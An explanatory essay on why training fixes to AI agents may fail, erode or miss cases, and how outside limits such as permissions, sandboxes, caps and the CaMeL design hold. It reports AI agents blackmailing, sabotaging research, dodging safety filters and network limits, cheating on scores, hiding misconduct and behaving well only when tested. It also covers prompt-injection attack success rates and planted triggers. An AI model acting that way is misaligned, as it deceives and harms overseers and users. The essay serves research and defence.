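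Across 16 tests, the average score rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of injection attacks against agents, some of which tried to make the agent send malicious emails, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On a public test that includes prompt injection, the gain was much smaller, from 88% to 91%.

Retraining made successful attacks on Guo and colleagues' model harder to find, but persistent attackers could still find them. Because a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can adapt, the researchers paid 127 people to break the models on the training tasks, with bonuses for success, and let them refine their attacks. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (52 compared with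 33). The researchers also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the retrained one, and the attacking model's success rate started low but gradually climbed.

The fix did little harm to the model's performance elsewhere. Scores on science and mathematics questions barely moved. In ordinary chat, the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The harm would have been greater without the training cases in which a request looked forbidden but was harmless, such as a question about a password that the instructions described as not confidential. When the researchers left those cases out, the average helpfulness score in safety tests was 0.61 instead of 0.77.

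In November 2025, Anthropic described a similar method, which plants injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for refusing to follow them. An automated attacker, with 100 attempts in each test environment, succeeded in 13.8% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% on the newer Claude Opus 4.5 before Anthropic added any outside safeguards. On a different benchmark, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Successive models differ in many ways besides their injection training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from that training. Guo and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared one model before and after one round of retraining.

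### Training away blackmail and sabotage

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in staged situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and repeated the tests.

| Training examples | Average misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 22% |
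| An AI declines similar temptations (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| An AI declines them and discusses its values and reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The plain demonstrations had little effect, even though they all showed the right conduct and closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons had a much larger effect. One plausible explanation is that a model could draw many lessons from an unexplained refusal to sabotage a rival AI, including the very narrow one of leaving rival AIs alone, while an explanation makes the broader principle clearer. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

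The advice examples had the most surprising effect. In them the user faces the temptation and the AI only talks, yet they changed what the model did when it had tools and faced a temptation itself. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, nearly all the benefit disappeared, so the quality of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

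Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution itself, mixed with fictional stories in which AIs behave well. In the best experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not designed to reduce blackmail. This supports the idea that a model can learn a general standard from one kind of text and apply it in another.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models in staged situations. Claude Opus 4.5, which the company trained with these methods, scored 0% on the misconduct tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that other situations could still lead it to act harmfully. Anthropic has since reported other misconduct by agents in simulated deployments, including altered records and a hidden code change. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use.

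### When AI agents do the retraining

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how cheap a training fix could become if AI agents did the research. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton had already automated fixes for problems such as political bias. Chen and colleagues covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, prompt injection, invented facts and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

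For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. They never saw the test questions and could not train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

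The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result each method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would have closed 75% of its gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its ordinary average would be 63%, but its geometric mean would be only 43%. Agents therefore gained little from a fix that worked on some benchmarks but barely helped on another.

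The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. The selected methods still helped on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The check on other abilities was rather lenient. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its score for general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following was so far below the original that the margins of error did not overlap. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop of as much as 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following fell after all ten fixes, and by 9.5 to 12 points after five of them. Any one of these falls could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten are. A company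 that relies on written instructions to control its agent might not accept such a large loss of instruction-following in exchange for less deception.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety research up to eight hours to propose methods. The participants produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human proposals, but this compares the agents' best methods with an average over six researchers. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%.

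Anthropic and the researchers both acknowledge that even that is not a direct comparison. Unlike the people, the agents could see how their ideas performed and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. The comparison does show the value of cheap repetition, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers paid each person.

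Most of this work used models with two to seven billion weights, which are much weaker than the agents that businesses use. In one experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. They tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full safety training. That is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already received some safety training, and the agents had used the same kind of audit to choose the best solution. The study also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive later training on other tasks.

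These agents needed supervision too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the winning methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

### What retraining can do that a permission cannot

In one of the blackmail tests, the agent's job was to read company emails and send suitable replies. The emails revealed that an employee was having an affair and was about to wipe the agent. Taking away the agent's ability to send email would have prevented the blackmail, but the agent couldn't have done its job. A simple permission to send email would allow threats as well as replies about meetings, and a filter for threats could miss one. Retraining changes which email the agent is likely to write.

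The same applies to several of the failures that Chen and colleagues studied. A sycophantic or overconfident agent does harm through its ordinary answers, so there is no separate action to block. Developers can require evidence for an answer or have a person check it, but they have to change the model to make its answers more honest.

Retraining can also teach a model to make distinctions that a simple rule would miss. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones that looked sensitive, such as scanning a network or testing a website for weaknesses. Over ten runs of each request, the model refused 89% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8% of the legitimate ones. A ban on scanning tools would stop security staff as well as criminals. But the model didn't refuse the other 11% of malicious requests, so a company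 that never needs to scan networks would be safer with the ban.

The best argument for retraining is that it can affect behaviour in situations nobody has listed. To write a rule against a trick, someone has to think of the trick first. Writing about its Atlas browser agent in December 2025, OpenAI described the places where an agent may meet hostile text as "an effectively unbounded surface area" that includes emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page. Nobody could write a separate rule for every possible message. Developers can't train on every situation either, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, but training can carry over from the cases they chose to others. Training on their advice examples reduced blackmail by an agent with access to company email, although no such agent appeared in the examples.

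A constraint, such as an account that cannot delete anything, can also cover situations nobody listed, so retraining has the advantage mainly when useful and harmful actions need the same permission. Even then, nobody can know in advance how far the training will carry over to new situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the tests, its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training.

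### What a low failure rate means for a busy agent

When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (single outputs from the model). They were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Still, 0.01% of a million completions is 100, and an agent may produce many completions in a single task. Incidents also increase with use, so if a developer halves the failure rate while use triples, the number of incidents rises by half.

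An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for very strong attacks on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. The shortfall suggests that the model reliably resists some attacks and is weak against others. Still, an attacker who made 100 attempts was about 13 times as likely to succeed as one who made a single attempt. With Opus 5, on the newer benchmark, the chance of success rose from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15.

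Because copies of a model share their weaknesses, an attacker who finds text that compromises one copy can put it on a public web page and wait for others to read it. Anthropic's system card notes that one such text can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. More than 0.2% of agents may therefore be at risk even if only 0.2% of individual attacks succeed.

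Very low failure rates are also hard to verify. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% shows that after *n* clean tests, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean tests, it could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, a developer would need about three million clean tests that resemble real use. A developer can therefore show with a few hundred tests that retraining has cut a fault from 22% to 3%, but would need far more to show that an agent handling a million deletions will almost never choose the wrong customer.

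## Why do some training fixes fail to last or to carry over?

Suppose the retrained agent reads each account's status before it deletes anything, and it passes several hundred tests without deleting a paused account. A few months later, the developer trains the model further to write better emails, and the agent starts deleting paused accounts again.

Training a model on one task can undo a fix to how it does another, because both tasks use the same weights. A nurse who has learned to check drug labels, by contrast, is unlikely to lose the habit by taking a course in letter-writing. Engineers use the term "regression" for a fault that appears or returns because of a later change to the software. A fix can also fail without any later change, because it never covered the situations where the agent now works or because it caused a different fault that the tests missed.

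### Later training can erode a fix

In 2023, companies could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through an online service, or download the weights of Meta's Llama 2 and fine-tune those themselves. Both models already had safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested how fine-tuning by a customer with no bad intentions affected that training. The researchers fine-tuned the models on public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers, going through each collection once, and then gave them 330 requests that the companies' own policies prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows how often an answer scored 5.

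| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (text) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (text) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (text) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (text) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The penalty in fine-tuning measures only how well the model predicts the new answers. It doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests, so the model may stop refusing them as its weights change. The new examples also show an assistant doing what the user asks, which may make the model more compliant in general.

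Mixing safety examples into the new training data helped only partly. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%, still four times the original rate.

Those models are old, but newer work has found the same problem. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on apparently harmless agent tasks made agents less likely to refuse harmful ones, across several models and kinds of task. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The share of prohibited requests that got an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

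### Why refusals break before other abilities

One reason is that safety training may change only the start of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. That version could already continue a refusal sensibly, so safety training had to do little more than make the opening words likely.

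To see whether training had taken this shortcut, they compared the two versions token by token on harmful answers, using a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

divergence at one position = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is the probability the safety-trained model assigns to a token, and *q* is the probability the model without safety training assigns to it. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When an answer already had a harmful opening, the safety-trained models often continued it, and their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50% as the opening got longer.

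Ordinary training gives a model little practice at refusing once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a crime and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never gets as far as the harmful middle of an answer, so there is little harmful text to penalise. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by adding examples in which an answer starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal.

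Later researchers have had some success with this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers with a version that introduces the pairs in stages. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state registers harm more clearly as a harmful answer goes on. The model seems to have the information it needs to stop, but that information doesn't control the output.

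Guo, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about erosion. A language model has a series of layers, and the last ones turn its internal calculations into probabilities for the next token. After the harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. When the researchers copied internal states between the original and the fine-tuned model, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. They also measured how sharply the model's probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2 times for refusals but 1.2 times for science answers, which would explain why later training damages refusals first.

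A few safety examples brought the refusals back, as we would expect if fine-tuning overrides a refusal without erasing it. A developer can therefore recover from this kind of erosion quickly, provided it catches the damage by retesting the old faults after each update. Training methods that limit how far the weights move gave some protection at first, but less as the amount of new data grew.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several alternatives to this explanation, including the ideas that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights and that later training pulls a model back towards its pretraining because pretraining used so much more data. These explanations could all be partly true. But most of this research concerns refusals in chat, which is a different task from checking an account before deleting it.

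### A fix that mostly lasted

An agent can do harm while carrying out a proper request. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested mainly this kind of failure, using 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and the agent has to work out that it should keep the important ones. In another, a user says a patient needs a larger dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. One small model guessed a dose and wrote it over the patient's existing order. After safety training, the same model asked what the dose should be.

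Plaut had expected to show that later training would destroy safe behaviour, but the 19 open-weight models he tried showed too little of it to begin with. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for more information. So he trained four of them for safety himself, using pairs of better and worse attempts, and then trained them again for helpfulness alone. He measured how much of the first improvement survived:

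persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A value of 0 means the second round wiped out the safety gain, and 1 means it did no damage. The average was 0.84, and the lowest for any model was 0.64.

This is the most encouraging evidence for the company with the deletion agent, because the agent's fault is much closer to Plaut's tasks than to a chatbot's refusals. Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness may overlap in such work. Refusing a request is the opposite of helping, but an agent that checks which files matter can still finish the job, so helpfulness training is less likely to remove the habit of checking.

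Plaut hasn't ruled out another explanation, that his helpfulness training was weak. This is more plausible because almost none of the helpfulness gain survived when he trained for helpfulness first and safety second (0.11 under one setting and 0.04 under another). Both rounds also used the same tasks, whereas a developer's later training may cover quite different ones. And he studied four small models with one training method and one benchmark, so we can't assume that 84% of a commercial agent's training fix would survive its next update.

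### A fix for one fault can cause another

Across all of Plaut's combinations of training, the agents that gained most in safety also lost most in helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. The trade-off remained when agents were trained for both at once, although that experiment had few examples. The company could end up with an agent that never deletes a paused account because it asks staff about every account, which would leave staff doing the job themselves.

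A model can learn to be both helpful and safe, although Plaut's training method didn't achieve this. His training data included attempts that scored well on both measures, often because the agent looked up the missing information and then acted. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that he tested without retraining, scored 2.60 out of 3 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. Phi 4, one of his small models, scored 2.69 and 1.74 before he retrained it.

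Side effects are harder to predict when a developer makes several changes in one update, because the changes can interact. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o may have arisen this way. Testing each change separately can't reveal a fault that comes from a combination. Ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so in practice the developer has to test the finished model, and even then will find only the faults it has tests for.

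Training fixes that work individually may cause problems together, roughly as drugs that are safe individually may harm a patient who takes several. A hospital can limit how many patients a new drug hurts by giving it to a few first, but a developer could send the same weights to every user at once, so it has to choose to release an update gradually.

### Narrow training can have broad effects

Some side effects have no obvious connection to what the developer taught. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned models on coding tasks where the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the model didn't mention. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

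One interpretation is that a model trained on the flawed code can either learn the narrow habit of writing insecure programs or become more like the sort of character who would secretly write them, and who behaves badly elsewhere too. Kutasov and colleagues relied on training carrying over in the same way when they reduced blackmail by training a model to give ethical advice. A developer who wants training to carry over to new situations therefore has to accept that mistakes in the training may carry over too.

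The damage from narrow training spreads unevenly across other questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the training helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but none did clearly better.

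Bad examples can slip into a large training set, and removing the obvious ones may not be enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on artificial records of agents using tools, then put it in a staged situation where it could leak information.

| Training data | How often the model leaked |
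|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.6% |
| Tool use with harmful behaviour | about 24% |
| A filtered version of that data | about 24% |
| Artificial tool use that was harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| ToolACE, another tool-use collection | 7.3% |

Filtering made no meaningful difference. Harmless artificial records also more than tripled the rate, so harmful content can't account for the whole increase. Something about learning to use tools from such records seems to have made leaking more likely, and the much smaller rise with ToolACE suggests that the choice of records matters. The effect appeared only in particular settings, so a developer could easily have missed it.

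### Some fixes hold only in familiar situations

An agent checking whether an account is closed may have to read a status field in a database at one company and a chain of emails at another. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) offers a reason why training on the first may not help with the second. In its experiments, one model learned to imitate a teacher that carried out tasks safely, and another learned to imitate a teacher that ignored safety. Both did about equally well on the tasks they had trained on, but on new tasks the model with the safe teacher was considerably worse at matching its teacher.

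The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in a complicated way. "Delete the record" means much the same everywhere, but the check that should come first differs between systems. If so, adding more examples of the same few tasks may do little to improve safety on other tasks.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It set up several defences using 55 file-system tasks, then tested them with eight other kinds of tool, including databases, a terminal and online shops. Without a defence, attacks on the agents succeeded between 41.0% and 63.4% of the time, depending on the model. The MAGE defence reduced this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and the paper's own method, ReDiR, reduced it further in nearly every case. Safety can evidently carry over to unfamiliar tools. But some of the defences collected records of past experience instead of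 changing the model, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how well retraining carries over.

A fix can also remove bad behaviour from ordinary conversation but leave it in situations that resemble the original bad training. Dubiński and colleagues looked for this in models with emergent misalignment. They asked each model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and repeated them with a cue from the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue could be as small as an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text.

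| Training | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
| GPT-4o: good chat examples with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: good chat examples with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
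| GPT-4.1: insecure code that the user requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The fourth row is the closest to a training fix, because the developer finds that a model behaves badly and then trains it on good examples. This worked quite well. Even with the cue, only about one answer in 250 was bad, and the bad answers came from two of the eight questions. Diluting the bad data (second row) was much less effective, although the two methods would have looked almost equally good if tested only on ordinary questions. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) also found that harmless training only partly repaired damaged models that work with images.

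Training probably leaves these remnants because good chat examples give the model little information about how to act in a coding task. The model can match those examples by behaving well in chat, without changing its behaviour when it sees the format of the bad examples. Similarly, an agent that learned from typed requests to respect account pauses might ignore those pauses when it receives a spreadsheet.

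Another method, inoculation prompting, is meant to prevent the spread. During the risky training, the developer adds an instruction that permits the bad behaviour, for example by saying that shortcuts are allowed in this exercise. The model can then learn the behaviour as something the instruction called for, and its general character changes less.

A training fix can also leave behind a cue that brings the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a user asked the model's name in the same format as those answers, it gave Hitler's 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But when the researchers included that instruction with the question, the rate was almost 100%. Even "Never adopt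 any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, which suggests the model had tied the behaviour to the instruction's wording more than to its meaning.

These are artificial experiments, but developers face a similar problem with reward hacking. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which later safety training left a model misaligned only in some contexts. Inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning did substantially reduce the wider misconduct. The method may be better suited to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers rather than another model's, the original instruction triggered bad answers 11.6% of the time instead of 21.6%, and similar instructions triggered none. But the same change didn't reliably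 help Qwen3-32B, an open model.

### Why tests can miss a failed fix

A fault that depends on a cue is easy to overlook because more tests of the wrong kind won't find it. The overall failure rate is an average over tasks with and without the cue:

failure rate = (share of tasks with the cue × failure rate with it) + (share without the cue × failure rate without it)

Suppose the cue appears in one in 50 real tasks, and the agent fails 22.3% of the tasks with the cue and none of the others. It would fail about 4,500 times in a million tasks. If the developer's tests never include the cue, the agent will pass them all, whether there are 300 or three million.

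A developer can look for such faults by including features of the training data in its tests, as Dubiński and colleagues did. They knew what they had planted, but someone checking a commercial model would have to guess which of the many details in its training might matter. Few people would think to ask about a fishing trip to find out whether a model had learned from poisonous recipes.

The most troublesome cue would be the test itself. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which it might infer from an invented company, unusually tidy files or a suspiciously convenient temptation. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, it would appear safe in testing but be unsafe in real use, however varied the tests were. Training could unintentionally teach a model to behave this way, because developers often train models on artificial scenarios much like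 the ones they use for testing. A driver may likewise slow down only near speed cameras, but road authorities can also count crashes on roads without cameras. Developers similarly need records from real use, and these accumulate slowly for rare faults.

Penalising detected misconduct can also teach a model to conceal it, much as blame discourages people from reporting their mistakes. A developer therefore has to keep some of its evidence out of training. If it trains on every test, it loses its independent check on whether the training worked.

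### Changes made earlier in training may last longer

Nearly all the fixes described so far were made after pretraining, when the model had already learned most of what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a change to pretraining would be harder to undo. They wanted models that lacked certain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so they removed documents about it before training began.

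A program first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filters, and tested them on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

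The filtered models did much worse on those questions and about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. More importantly, the change lasted. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps, but the filtered models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of dangerous material, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

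Some fixes probably fail to last because later training often suppresses an ability without removing it, so more training can bring it back. A model that never learned the ability would have to learn it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't very many, but they think the cost of assembling good material would be the greater obstacle, since the collection and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

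Filtering has a serious weakness for agents, because they can search for what they don't know. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models could use it to answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods worked better together, but none of the safeguards worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The models were small, had no training as assistants, and answered fixed questions instead of carrying out tasks.

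The larger limitation is that filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Other researchers had removed rude and harmful text from pretraining data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training than models that had seen such text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests can emerge without any particular document. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

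Deleting the wrong customer's records is a tendency in this sense. It takes no rare knowledge, only a delete command and a failure to check, so a developer couldn't prevent it by removing particular documents from the training data. Even where filtering would work, the developer would have to train a new model from scratch, which is far slower and more expensive than fine-tuning the old one. For most faults in an agent already in use, the developer has to rely on the later kinds of training and check after every update that the fix still works.

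## How well do limits placed around an agent hold?

Later training can undo a training fix but not a limit outside the model. If the agent's database account doesn't have permission to delete data, the agent can't delete anything through that account, however much its weights have changed.

Such a limit is also much easier to check than a trained behaviour, which can take millions of tests to verify. An engineer can log in with the agent's account, try to delete a dummy record and see whether the database blocks the deletion. The database applies the same rule every time, so it doesn't matter how the agent words its request or whether it recognises a test. But the result holds only for that account as it was configured when the engineer tested it.

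### What each limit guarantees

Least privilege means giving the operator only the access its task needs. For example, an agent that writes sales reports can have an account that can read orders but not change them. Any attempt to change an order then fails, whatever caused it. The limit doesn't prevent mistakes within the permitted access, so the agent could still report the wrong totals or include a customer's home address.

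An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a separate computer or a walled-off part of one. If the agent breaks anything inside it, the company can discard the sandbox and start a new one. The rest of the business is safe because nothing connects it to the sandbox, so every connection someone adds for a task weakens that protection. Keeping test data apart from live data protects the live system in a similar way, until someone applies the tested work to it. A clean-up script that worked on 1,000 invented customers may still mishandle a real one with an unusual history.

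Reversible actions still allow mistakes but let people undo them, for example by restoring deleted records that the system keeps for 30 days. This works when the harm is a changed file or database, but not when a customer has already read a mistaken email.

Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* also lists limits on an agent's rate and scope among its controls. The effect of a cap is easy to calculate:

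largest daily loss = number of agents × actions allowed per agent × loss per action

If 20 copies may each delete 50 records a day, the company can lose at most 1,000 records in a day, even if every copy has the same fault. A single cap of 50 shared by all the copies would reduce that maximum to 50. A cap limits the damage even when nobody knows the error rate.

Human approval holds an action back until a person agrees to it. It guarantees that somebody agreed, but not that they understood the request.

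### Filters that are themselves trained models

A company can also place a filter between the agent and the outside world to remove planted instructions from documents or block suspicious tool requests. Many of these filters are trained models too, so they share the weaknesses that come from training.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a filter that detects 99% of attacks is useless for security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% it misses. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which Nasr and others defeated a combination of two trained defences every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease.

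Willison's standard is right for attacks but too strict for accidents. When an agent misreads a name, nobody is searching for a gap in the filter, so a filter that caught 99% of mistaken deletions would cut the losses to a hundredth.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent that older attack by telling the database which part of a request is the command and which is data, so that it never runs the data. A language model has no such division. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, the instruction and the text of the CV are both just tokens from which the model predicts the next one. Training can make the model favour the recruiter's instruction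 over any in the CV, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed.

He therefore advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to rely more on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that restrict what the system can do. They should log the agent's tool requests, because failed requests may reveal an attack early. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

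David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an agent that reads emails from strangers should have no more power than the company would give a stranger. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent much useful work, such as reading an email and then acting on it for the user.

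### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to make such work safe. It develops a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the agent between two language models. One model, the planner, writes a program for the task and never receives untrusted text, which is handled by a second model that has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and enforces the rules.

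Willison illustrates the design with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

| Step | What happens | What the interpreter checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner reads the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the last email, get Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address | Nothing yet, because no tool has run |
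| 2 | The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted | The rules always allow fetching |
| 3 | The reader finds an address in the email | The answer must have the form of an email address, and it inherits the untrusted tag |
| 4 | The program reaches the command to send | The recipient must be one the user trusts; otherwise the interpreter can ask the user |

If the email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox, that line never reaches the planner. The program has no forwarding step, and the reader has no forwarding tool. The hidden line might still cause the reader to return a stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design did not prevent this, as the DeepMind paper pointed out. CaMeL tags the address as coming from an untrusted email, so the interpreter checks it before sending.

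*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags and rules in more detail. Each tag records where a value came from and who may read it. Each rule is a short piece of code that checks the requested tool, the values passed to it and their tags, then allows or denies the request. Neither model can override a rule, even when it makes a mistake.

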